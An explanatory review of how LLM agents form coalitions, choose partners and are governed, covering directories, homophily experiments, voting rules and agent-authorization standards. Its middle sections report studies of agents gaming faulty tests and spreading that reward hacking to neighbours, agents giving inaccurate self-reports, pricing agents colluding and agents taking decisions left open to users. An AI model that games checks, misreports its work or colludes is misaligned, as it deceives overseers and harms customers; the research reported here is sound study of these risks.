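Briman and colleagues first simulated agents as points on a map, choosing a place for a picnic. With up to 1,000 agents, the process nearly always reached a majority. The only runs that failed to do so combined coalition discipline with agents that never approved anything worse than the status quo, and some of those were still going after 10,000 rounds. In runs that finished, discipline led to compromises closer to the members' ideals.

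They then used sentences of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming. GPT-3.5 wrote the agents' ideal sentences, and another program converted each one into a list of 512 numbers to measure how far apart two sentences were in meaning. To merge two clusters, GPT-3.5 drafted ten sentences that combined their texts, and the mediator proposed the draft closest to the weighted average of the two texts.

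| What the mediator proposed | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| The best of ten drafts (three versions of the prompt) | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| A single draft | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Drafting a compromise helped a lot, and choosing from ten drafts helped a little more. But the same distance measure selected the drafts and determined how the agents voted. A real person might reject a sentence that the program rates as close to their own, because a single word like "not" or "nuclear" can matter a great deal. The study includes no human voters, and its agents are not language models that can argue or change their minds.

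The process also doesn't check whether the final cluster is stable. Agents compare each proposal with the status quo, not with their current cluster's text. In the small example, B leaves a cluster that has its ideal text for one whose text it likes less. That makes sense if only a majority can replace the status quo, but a member of the winning cluster might still prefer a different majority. Briman and colleagues suggest letting agents compare proposals with their current text as an extension. They also assume that the mediator knows every agent's ideal. An agent could exaggerate its position to pull the weighted average towards what it wants, and they leave that problem to later work.

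## Whom do language-model agents choose, and what does that do to the system?

The agents in the coalition experiment all belonged to one small pool. In an open network with thousands of agents from different companies, an agent first needs a shortlist of partners. It usually gets one from a directory where owners describe what their agents can do.

### From a directory to a team

*Internet of Agents* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2024) described an early directory of this kind for language-model agents. A new agent registers with a central server by submitting a description of its skills. An agent with a job to do can then use one tool to search the directory for agents whose descriptions match the traits it specifies, even if the wording differs, and another to open a group chat with the agents it picks. After each search, the agent's language model decides whether to search again or open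 the chat.

In one example, an agent has to write a research paper. It searches for four keywords, including "Paper Writing" and "LLM Expert", and the server returns four agents. It invites two of them, one with access to scholarly databases and one that specialises in academic writing. While reviewing the literature, the database agent needs help with PDF files, so it runs its own search and opens a smaller chat with a PDF expert. The database agent now belongs to two teams, so the teams don't form a partition. The agent that opens a chat chooses its members, and the procedure has no step for an invited agent to refuse.

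Chen and colleagues tested team formation on 625 tasks and 1,500 agent profiles generated with GPT-4. The right partner for a task was the agent whose profile GPT-4 had written to suit it. The test therefore measures how well a search matches tasks to descriptions. It can't measure whether the descriptions are true, because the profiles didn't describe real agents.

*Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six existing directories. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's owner describes it on a card published at a standard address on the owner's website. The MCP Registry, a catalogue of servers that provide agents with tools and data, requires publishers to prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain. Microsoft's directory automatically lists agents that a company builds with Microsoft's software. The paper proposes converting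 each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "path planning" also finds an agent that offers "route optimization".

### What a description is worth

In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) list false capability claims, impersonation and tampering with search indexes as threats. Their design resembles the system that looks up web addresses. A root keeps a list of trusted registries, the registries enrol agents, and a third layer answers searches. Certificates confirm that an agent is the one that registered, and a public log reveals changes to its record.

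These checks mainly establish who an agent is. If the company that owns agent C registers it correctly but advertises skills C doesn't have, C will still pass every check. Guo, Wang and colleagues suggest testing claims with benchmarks, trial runs or endorsements from other agents. Endorsements are the weakest of the three, because an attacker could fake them with a Sybil attack.

An agent's track record is reliable only if someone else keeps it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

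Agents also read descriptions poorly when they choose. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents pick tools from a directory by giving them pairs of listings that differed in one respect. Adding vague praise, such as "world-class", changed which tool the agents picked, and adding a checkable specification had no more effect than praise. Praise next to a numerical limit even drew agents towards tools that couldn't do the job. A warning about sales language helped only one of five models. When two listings were identical, a tool's share of picks was about 72 percentage points higher when it came first, although Claude preferred the second position. The paper recommends that directories show capabilities and limits in fixed fields, keep sales text away from the choosing agent and randomise the order.

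Response speed can matter even more than position. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents received offers from simulated businesses. Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time. *PriceBench* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. An agent seeking work could therefore gain more by answering first than by doing the job better.

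### Six candidates with the same ability

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied which partner an agent picks when the candidates are presented as equally capable. In each of 375 trials, a host agent received a task, such as planning a software company's entry into the Japanese market, and chose one partner from six candidates. The prompt stated that the candidates had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost and differed only in personality.

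Five of the candidates were each high on one of the Big Five personality traits, and the sixth was average on all of them. Each description combined a strength with a drawback. For example, the conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts" but is slow to abandon a plan, and the agreeable one is warm and cooperative but reluctant to disagree. Wang and colleagues randomized the candidates' names and order and found no sign that position affected the choice.

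The host had no personality in the first 150 trials and one of the five marked personalities in the other 225.

| Candidate | Share of picks by neutral hosts | Share of picks by hosts with the same personality |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | – |

The task largely determined the choice. Neutral hosts picked the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for at least 90% of tasks in planning, problem solving and summarising information. For analytical tasks, 60% chose the conscientious candidate and 37% the neurotic one, usually because it would look for mistakes. No host in either part of the study chose the agreeable candidate.

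Wang and colleagues consider this a misjudgement, because a 2006 review of research on human teams found that more agreeable teams did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.24. But a 2024 review put the correlation at only 0.08, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the chosen pairs worked. The hosts' preference looks reasonable given the descriptions. Finishing what one starts is arguably an ability, even though the prompt described the candidates as equally capable, and a partner that won't point out errors is of limited use for most of these tasks. The hosts might have chosen the agreeable candidate more often if the descriptions had listed different drawbacks.

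Hosts with a personality chose a candidate like themselves in 11.1% of trials, compared with 16.7% if they had chosen at random. Wang and colleagues' own figures count against one of the explanations they offer, that hosts followed the task and most of them didn't have the personality it called for. If every host had chosen as the neutral hosts did, the five types would have chosen their own type 68.7%, 22.0%, 9.3%, 0% and 0% of the time, which averages 20% and is above chance.

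Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the conscientious hosts, which chose other conscientious agents 13 times instead of the expected 31. They typically reasoned that they could already carry out a plan and needed a partner to supply ideas or catch mistakes. This supports the paper's other explanation, that hosts look for what they lack. However, every host ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so this is evidence about only one model.

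### Why other experiments found the opposite

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, found homophily, the tendency to connect with those who resemble oneself, in every model they tested. They gave 50 agents a hobby, a favourite colour and a location, each drawn at random from three options, and let each agent form up to five links.

They measured homophily with a coefficient that compares the share of links between similar agents with the share expected by chance:

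coefficient = (actual share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

With three equally common colours, about a third of random links would join agents with the same favourite. If two thirds of the links joined such agents, the coefficient would be (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. The coefficients for hobby, colour and location were all positive, and favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby.

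Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from four models. They told the agent that it was "a new member joining a growing social network", gave it one attribute, such as its age group or political orientation, and showed it up to 50 existing members with their attributes and numbers of connections. In the main tests, the agent had to choose three of these members. Political orientation produced the most homophily, and education and gender the least. GPT-4o mini chose almost exclusively members like itself for nearly every attribute.

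These agents had no task to do. Their prompt described a social network, so similarity was one of the few reasons they had for choosing anyone, even similarity in traits like favourite colour that wouldn't help with a task. Wang and colleagues' hosts had a task and read about traits relevant to work. Each host also chose only one partner, so choosing a copy of itself would have added no new skill.

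One of Papachristou and Yuan's own results supports this explanation. They had agents choose links using data from real networks. In a network of college friends, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds that GPT-4 would choose a candidate by about seven. In a company network, where each person was either a manager or a subordinate, the same increase divided the odds by about six. Agents that represented employees often sought links with managers, who could presumably do more for them.

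The experiments also used different models, and none changed the task while keeping the model and attributes the same. A simple test would be to offer Wang and colleagues' six candidates to hosts that are joining a social club.

Papachristou and Yuan also ran a version in which the chosen agent had to confirm the link. The agent always confirmed, so the right to refuse had no effect. In Ali's bargaining games, by contrast, agents vetoed any plan that would have reduced their group's points. Perhaps agents refuse partners only when they know what they would lose by accepting.

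### How some agents become central

Both studies also found preferential attachment, the tendency of agents that already have many connections to attract more. In the standard model, a newcomer's chance of linking to a member is proportional to how many connections that member already has. If four members have 7, 6, 4 and 2 connections, the first gets the link 7 times out of 19, or 37% of the time. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents knew only how many connections each member had, their choices were closer to always picking the member with the most.

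In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied which agents become central when they work on a task together. In one task, each agent sees only part of the evidence needed to answer a question. In another, agents debate and then revise their answers. Each network has two types of agent, which differ in their underlying model, their role or both.

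The network starts with two unconnected agents of each type and develops over 100 steps. At each step, a program called the administrator has a new agent approach existing agents, has existing agents approach a new one, or pairs up existing agents. The sender writes a message to persuade the receiver to connect. The receiver then decides how much communication to allow by limiting message length, the number of further rounds and reasoning effort. The administrator scales these amounts so that every step adds the same total.

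The administrator's choice of senders already favours prominent agents. If R is one of the two types, then

chance that an existing sender is of type R = (amount sent by R so far + ξ × number of R agents) / (amount sent by all so far + ξ × number of all agents).

The constant ξ gives agents that have sent little a chance of being chosen to send. Suppose ξ is 1 and 50 agents, half of each type, have exchanged 150 units of communication, with type R agents sending 120. The chance that the next sender is of type R is then (120 + 25) / (150 + 50), or 72.5%. The administrator chooses receivers in the same way, based on how much each type has received.

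The feedback comes partly from the protocol. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this and explain that no agent in a large network can consider every other agent. The rule applies equally to both types, so it can't explain why the same type usually comes out ahead. But it can turn a small preference into a large gap, and they did not test how large the gap would be with equal exposure. A directory that listed its most popular agents first would have a similar effect.

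They also prove that each type's share of communication settles down. If θ is type R's share after *t* steps and Δ is its share of the communication added in the next step, the new share is

θ + (Δ − θ) / (*t* + 1).

The changes get smaller as *t* grows, and θ approaches a value at which the expected Δ equals θ. The proof assumes that only one such stable value exists. If the feedback were strong enough to create several, chance events in the first few steps could decide which type became dominant. In two tests, one with a pair of GPT models and one with a pair of Gemini models, their model's predictions were off by about 10% and 11% on average.

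### When the stronger model is not the central one

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing the amount of communication it sends by the amount it receives. If type R sends 60% of the total and receives 40%, its influence is 1.5, and the other type's is about 0.67.

When the types differed only in their models, the stronger model usually became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and with a large and a small Llama model. The size of the gap varied with the task.

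An agent's role could make it more influential than an agent running on a stronger model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents told to explain answers had more influence than agents told to verify them. Debaters who argued for a position had more than those who argued against it, and analysts told to be comprehensive had more than those told to be selective. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then ran the more influential roles on a weaker Gemini model and left the others on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents on the weaker model were still usually more influential.

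They call this a glass ceiling, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior posts. The comparison seems too strong for the explainers and verifiers. A verifier reads what others write and comments where necessary, so it will receive a lot and send little even if everybody respects its judgement, and the measure counts that as low influence. The debate is a better example, because both sides have to make a case.

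To study how information spreads, Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and had the agents communicate for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When reliable agents were central, the share of correct answers rose from round to round and the share of made-up claims fell. When less reliable agents were central, the reverse happened. False claims that started with central agents reached much of the network, while those that started at the edge often stayed there.

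This test shows that a central position amplifies whatever an agent says, true or false. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test doesn't directly show what happens when a weaker model is at the centre. Reducing what the more prominent role could send to the other improved results modestly when the prominent agents were less reliable, but worsened results when those agents were more reliable.

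For a firm, this means the wording of a role prompt may determine which agent's mistakes spread. If agent A is prompted to explain its plans at length and agent F to flag security problems briefly, the other agents may take in much more from A than from F, even if F runs on the better model.

### Cheating that passes between neighbours

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from those they work with. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

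Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. When an AI reviewer assigned the marks, it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

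Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without any marks. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

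The planted cheater doesn't explain all the cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 other agents that could choose whether to cheat. Since 11% cheated in the first round, most of the cheaters can't have copied it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did after seeing an empty record. Cheating therefore seems to have started in several places and spread from each.

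Cheating also depended on the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated. The 2% figure probably includes these agents. If so, the gap between 2% and 44% is larger than it was on the first problem alone. The experiments in which Vaid controlled exactly what each agent saw are better evidence that agents copy cheats.

When cheating agents end up together, it is hard to tell whether they influenced each other or sought each other out. Vaid's agents didn't choose their neighbours, so the cheaters can't have sought each other out. Real cases are less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have discovered the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have reached those most inclined to use it.

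The fixed neighbourhoods probably also limited the spread. No agent in the clustered networks had more than six readers. Cheating reached 26% of agents in those networks and 34% in networks with random links, although Vaid warns that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. In a network like Zhang and Krishnamurthy's, a few agents could have far more readers, and a cheat by one of them could reach most of the others in a single round.

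Choosing partners by their track record could make matters worse. In Vaid's tasks, the automatic check rejected every honest solution and accepted every cheat, so a directory that ranked agents by how much of their work was accepted would put the cheaters at the top.

It also matters who the neighbours are, since warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

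### Following the majority

Agents also copy one another when there is nothing to gain. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's opinion and chose again. The prompt contained no instruction to agree.

For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the same formula:

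*P* = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1].

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, and the function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. With a 60–40 split, *m* is 0.2, so an agent with a β of 2 joins the majority 69% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 joins it 55% of the time.

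If β is below 1, the group moves far from an even split only by chance. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, the group needs a β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a largest group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The limit generally rose with a model's ability, so it is probably higher for current models than for these older ones.

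De Marzo and colleagues used this process to form clusters from 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B. If a group still disagreed after about ten turns per agent, the program split it by opinion, and each part started again with new random opinions. The program kept splitting groups until they were small enough to agree twice in a row. These groups are stable in a different sense from those in a hedonic game, because the agents had no preferences about partners and the program did the splitting.

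Studies differ on why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents have trouble noticing a slim majority in a long list. Its evidence is that they follow a 75–25 majority perfectly at any group size. If so, showing them totals instead of a list might remove the limit on group size. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list, which suggests that misreading isn't the whole explanation.

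The experiment had no right answer, so it couldn't test whether agents resist a wrong majority. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of individually well-aligned agents settled into misaligned behaviour purely through conformity. Removing the conditions that had caused the shift did not simply reverse it.

The size of a cluster can also affect what it agrees on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words, such as "old" or "young". In small groups, early chance events largely decided the result. Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, every group of the same model chose the same word. If a firm divided 200 identical agents into clusters of five, different clusters might adopt different conventions and have trouble working together later. One large group would be more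 consistent, but it could adopt the model's built-in bias every time.

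## Whose preferences should count, and who should have the last word?

Any rule that combines preferences needs a list of whose preferences to combine. In the example with A, B and C, each agent had one entry. But A and B work for the same software firm and C works for an outside database company, so counting agents gives the firm twice as much say. The list could instead contain the agents' principals, the operator that runs the system, or outsiders affected by the agents' work.

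### Counting agents or counting principals

Suppose that the values of A and B both measure time saved for the firm. Adding them gives the firm's own value for each partition:

| Partition | Software firm (A and B) | Database company (C) |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 3 | 0 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 1 | −2 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 3 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 7 | −1 |

When the agents voted by their own values, the partition {B, C}, {A} beat {A, B, C} by two votes to one, because B gets 3 from it instead of 2. But B's vote leaves the firm worse off by 4. If B had voted for what is best for the firm, {A, B, C} would have won by two votes to one. With one vote per principal, the two partitions tie.

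Principals have a strong claim to be on the list because they pay for the work and live with the results. An agent's own preference is still useful as information, since B may know better than the firm how much A's requests slow it down. (If an agent had interests of its own, they would be a separate reason to count it, but whether any current AI system has such interests is disputed.)

It isn't always clear who the principal is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this depends on the context, and that appealing to "human values" can't settle it because people value conflicting things. An agent may also serve several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts between them. Without one, a language model may favour whoever writes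 most assertively or appears most often.

The operator has costs too. If each pair of agents that coordinate costs it *c* in computing, {A, B, C} is worth 6 − 3*c* overall and {B, C}, {A} is worth 4 − *c*. Once *c* exceeds 1, leaving A out gives the higher total. Counting this cost seems fair. Counting the operator's commission is harder to defend, because the commission could make the operator want agents to work together whether or not their principals benefit.

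Outsiders include the people who use the search page and the client whose bills are wrong. They usually have no agent in the pool, so they can neither vote nor leave.

### What an agent's preference is evidence of

AI agents already book travel, negotiate and buy things for people, as Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Suppose such an agent must choose a group of households to join for buying electricity. Its ranking of the groups may come from what its owner told it, the owner's past choices, or the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

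Instructions and past choices are both incomplete evidence of what a person prefers. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares them in an experiment in which people chose between lotteries and wrote prompts for an agent that would choose for them. A prompt can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, but people can't fully put their preferences into words. A limited number of past choices usually fits many different preferences. Preferences about partners are probably even harder to convey to an agent, because most people have never chosen between groups of agents.

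The model fills in preferences that the user hasn't stated. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants wanted an agent that represented them rather than, say, an energy supplier. Personalising an agent made it look like their representative, although its training data and its developers' decisions also guided it in important ways. A single user can't easily notice this influence. If a million households used the same model and it slightly favoured one supplier's group, each recommendation would look personal, and only someone comparing many of them would see the pattern.

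The influence can also work against the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as a case in which an agent recommends more expensive options to people it infers to be wealthy:

E[*p*(*r*) | *θ* = high] > E[*p*(*r*) | *θ* = low].

Here *p*(*r*) is the price of the recommended option, *θ* is the user's inferred wealth, and E is the average. The definition applies whether or not the agent has any intentions, and even if the user has asked it not to consider how much they are willing to pay.

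One way to find out where a preference comes from is to change one thing at a time. If the owner's circumstances change in a way that matters and the ranking stays the same, the ranking probably doesn't reflect the owner's interest. If the ranking changes when only the model or the wording does, the difference comes from the model or the wording. The test also needs a repeat with nothing changed, to measure how much the answers vary anyway. In Du's experiment on group recommendations, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its recommendation in 15.2% of cases when Du presented the same abstract ratings as a choice of restaurant, compared with 8.0% when the prompt stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its recommendation in about 20% of cases either way, so the restaurant wording added nothing to its ordinary variation.

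Even an agent that knows its principal's interest may have good reason not to reveal it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that an honest and helpful answer to another party can harm the principal. If B belonged to a separate company and A admitted that its pages are useless without B, that company would have a reason to raise its price. A strategy-proof rule partly removes the problem, though A still needs some assurance that whoever runs the rule won't pass its ranking on.

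### Consulting the people affected

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences should count when companies train language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. In the usual method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This method assumes that each output has one correct score and that disagreement is error. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) similarly objects that the method treats conflicting preferences as noise when they may reflect real differences in values.

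Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider everyone a system affects. Since that is rarely feasible, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as for a citizens' assembly, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to others. Someone else would have to speak for small children and animals. Much of the work they review instead relied on evaluators recruited through online job platforms.

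They propose two main ways of combining the input. In one, several people rank the same outputs, and a rule merges their rankings before training. In the other, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate each output, and the rule combines the predicted ratings for a simulated population that resembles the people affected. The simulated population can be large and balanced, but its members can't correct the model when it predicts their ratings wrongly. Both methods state the rule openly, so people can argue about it.

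The paper's warnings about voting rules also apply to choosing clusters. Suppose two evaluators rate a proposed cluster 6 and a third rates it 3. The average is 5, but the third evaluator can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. If evaluators only want a result as close as possible to their own rating, they have no reason to lie when the median is used.

Near-identical options can also split a vote. Suppose 52% of voters want A to work with a testing agent and 48% prefer the documentation agent. If there are two copies of the testing agent and each voter names one favourite, each copy may get 26%, so the documentation agent wins. Conitzer and colleagues use the same percentages in an example about a restaurant with two floors. Copies are much more common among software agents than among restaurants, so a firm should avoid voting rules that let copies split the vote.

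When people disagree strongly, it may be better not to force them into a single decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners splitting up so that each group can go to its favourite restaurant. Different groups could likewise have their own AI systems. The groups could be fixed in advance, such as one per country, or formed after people have given their views. Dissatisfied users might also pool their resources and build their own system, which would be another case of coalition formation, with people as the agents.

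Conitzer and colleagues are cautious about building separate AI systems for different groups. Separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions, such as the US federal government, may need one system for everybody. The systems may also have to deal with one another, and their goals may conflict. The paper suggests avoiding competing systems if possible, or at least designing them so that conflict is less likely.

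### A centre, free choice or a mixture

A central controller can aim for the highest total welfare and follow chains of dependencies that single agents miss. It can also enforce limits, such as keeping apart two agents that hold sensitive data. If something goes wrong, it is clear who made the decision.

A centre can also arrange payments to those who lose, as described earlier. If the firm pays the database company 3 to accept {A, B, C}, both do better than they would under {B, C} and {A}.

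The main objection to central coordination is that whoever controls the centre decides whose losses are acceptable, and a mistake or a break-in there affects every cluster. The centre may also consult nobody. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function whose voters are the groups with a stake in it, and notes that many current systems take no democratic input. It calls this perhaps an even more extreme form of dictatorship, since an ordinary dictatorship responds to one voter.

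Agents' right to leave limits what a centre can do. If no agent may do worse than it would alone, the centre has to settle for the clusters {B, C} and {A}, which protects C but lowers A from 5 to 0.

The best argument for free choice is that it uses knowledge a centre would struggle to collect. The database company knows what an hour of C's time costs, and with 25 agents, nobody has to send a centre the values of 33 million possible clusters. Agents can also replace a failed partner without waiting for instructions. But they can refuse to work with an agent like A, even when including it would raise the total. Popular agents tend to attract still more partners, as the network experiments showed, and a new agent may have trouble getting its first job. The choice is also less free if the operator decides which agents appear first in a directory.

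Sun and colleagues favour a mixed design, in which some agents take on greater responsibility and the rest handle local details. They cite proposals for road traffic that select certain vehicles or software agents as regional leaders. Each leader manages its region's demands, and together they improve overall traffic flow. Sun and colleagues expect this design to combine the reach of a hierarchy with the resilience of a decentralised system. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment that compares the three designs.

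Who picks the leaders also remains unsettled. If the operator picks them, it can keep much of the central power while appearing to share it. If the agents elect them, somebody has to decide which agents may vote, which is the membership problem again. If leadership goes to whichever agents become prominent, it may depend on something as minor as the wording of a role prompt.

How the agents are divided into regions also affects the outcome. Suppose nine agents form three regions of three, each region elects a leader by majority, and the leaders decide by majority. Four supporters of a plan can outvote five opponents if two supporters are in one region and two are in another. The division into regions is itself a partition of the agents, so somebody must choose it too.

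A language model can also make the final decision by default. When Du's prompts left open who should decide how to combine two users' preferences, the three models picked an option themselves in 93% to 98% of the cases where the choice of rule mattered. A firm that wants to keep the final decision should say so explicitly, since the models asked the users when the prompts were explicit, as described earlier.

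When users keep the last word, some models ask them more often than necessary. In another set of cases, the users had different favourites but both of Du's rules picked the same option. With the decision reserved for the users, Claude Sonnet 5 still recommended an option in 65.3% of these cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 20.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.0%. Other reasonable rules might have picked different options, so some of the caution may have been justified. But a person who has to answer a question about every new cluster will probably start approving them without looking.

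### Good for the members and bad for everyone else

Suppose B and C both sell services to the public. If they form a cluster, B gains 3 and C gains 1. These gains might come from sharing work, which harms nobody, or from agreeing to charge more, which costs their customers 6. The agents' preferences are identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only those preferences must choose the same partition in both. The partition {B, C}, {A} is core stable and strongly popular even if B and C are a cartel. Counting the customers' loss in that case would lower the partition's total from 4 to −2, which is worse than leaving each agent on its own.

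No improvement to the voting rule can fix this, because the votes don't contain the missing information. Somebody has to look at prices or other effects outside the cluster. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of this risk from a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents running on language models arrived at prices above the competitive level by themselves.

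Carichon and colleagues argue more generally that developers should treat alignment as a continuing social process rather than a property of each agent alone, because agents influence one another. In their main example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

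The governments and the company might form a cluster that serves the big cities cheaply. Each agent would do what its principal wants, but people in remote villages would not be served. Carichon and colleagues propose that the agents' objectives should fit together without sacrificing the variety of users' values or human well-being. Where no plan satisfies everyone, they suggest choosing among the Pareto optimal ones. But which plans are Pareto optimal depends on whose preferences count. If only the four organisations count, a plan that ignores the villages can be Pareto optimal.

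They also warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many agents each make part of a decision, and that agents may defer to a dominant member of the group. Most of their evidence for this comes from studies of people, and they acknowledge that existing simulations were not designed to measure such problems in AI agents. The later experiments in which cheating spread between agents support the general point that a group can change how its members behave.

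One remedy is to give outsiders their own agent. Forster and colleagues propose a recommendation system in which users, providers and third parties each have at least one agent. In tourism, a third-party agent could represent residents who want fewer crowds. Each agent ranks the possible recommendations, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The system would also measure how much each party influenced the result, so residents could see whether their agent ever affects it.

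Forster and colleagues have not yet tested this design, and it has two weak points. The designers identify the third parties in advance, so a group they overlook gets no agent. An agent with one vote can also be outvoted. If a plan benefits users and hotels by 1 each and harms residents by 10, it still passes by two votes to one.

Giving outsiders a veto would prevent that, but would also let them block plans that harm them only slightly. Conitzer and colleagues also mention treating ethical principles as voters. A rule against price fixing could then be given a vote, or the operator could enforce it as a limit. Enforcement is more reliable against a cartel whose members all agree, but it requires someone with power over the clusters. This is a reason to keep at least a small central authority.

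### Who may authorise agents to work together?

Standards bodies have started to deal with part of this problem. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It raises the questions of how an agent can prove its authority to take an action and how to handle agents that act on somebody's behalf. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would therefore include A and B, but C's position would depend on how far the firm trusts the database company. The work was continuing in October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject.

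The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on the same problem. In June 2026, its group for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to another, took on agents acting for users (IETF, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, 2026). There are now several dozen competing drafts, and two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth (Flanagan, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, 2026). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards instead of inventing new ones, and a working group has adopted the draft.

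When agents delegate in a chain, it is unclear how much of the firm's permission reaches the last one. For example, the firm may let A ask B for help, B may then ask C, and C may ask an agent at a fourth company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, explains that existing systems were built for a single organisation or trusted area and a small number of steps. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* adds that no standard yet provides a permanent record of which agent used whose credentials, for what, and through which chain.

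These documents are drafts and proposals, not laws, and they mostly concern what a single agent may do for somebody. Whether two agents may work together is a separate question. A might have permission to see clients' names and C to see payment records, but together they could link the two. Booth and colleagues ask who determines how sensitive the combined information is when a single agent gains access to new data. A cluster also gains such access whenever a new member joins.

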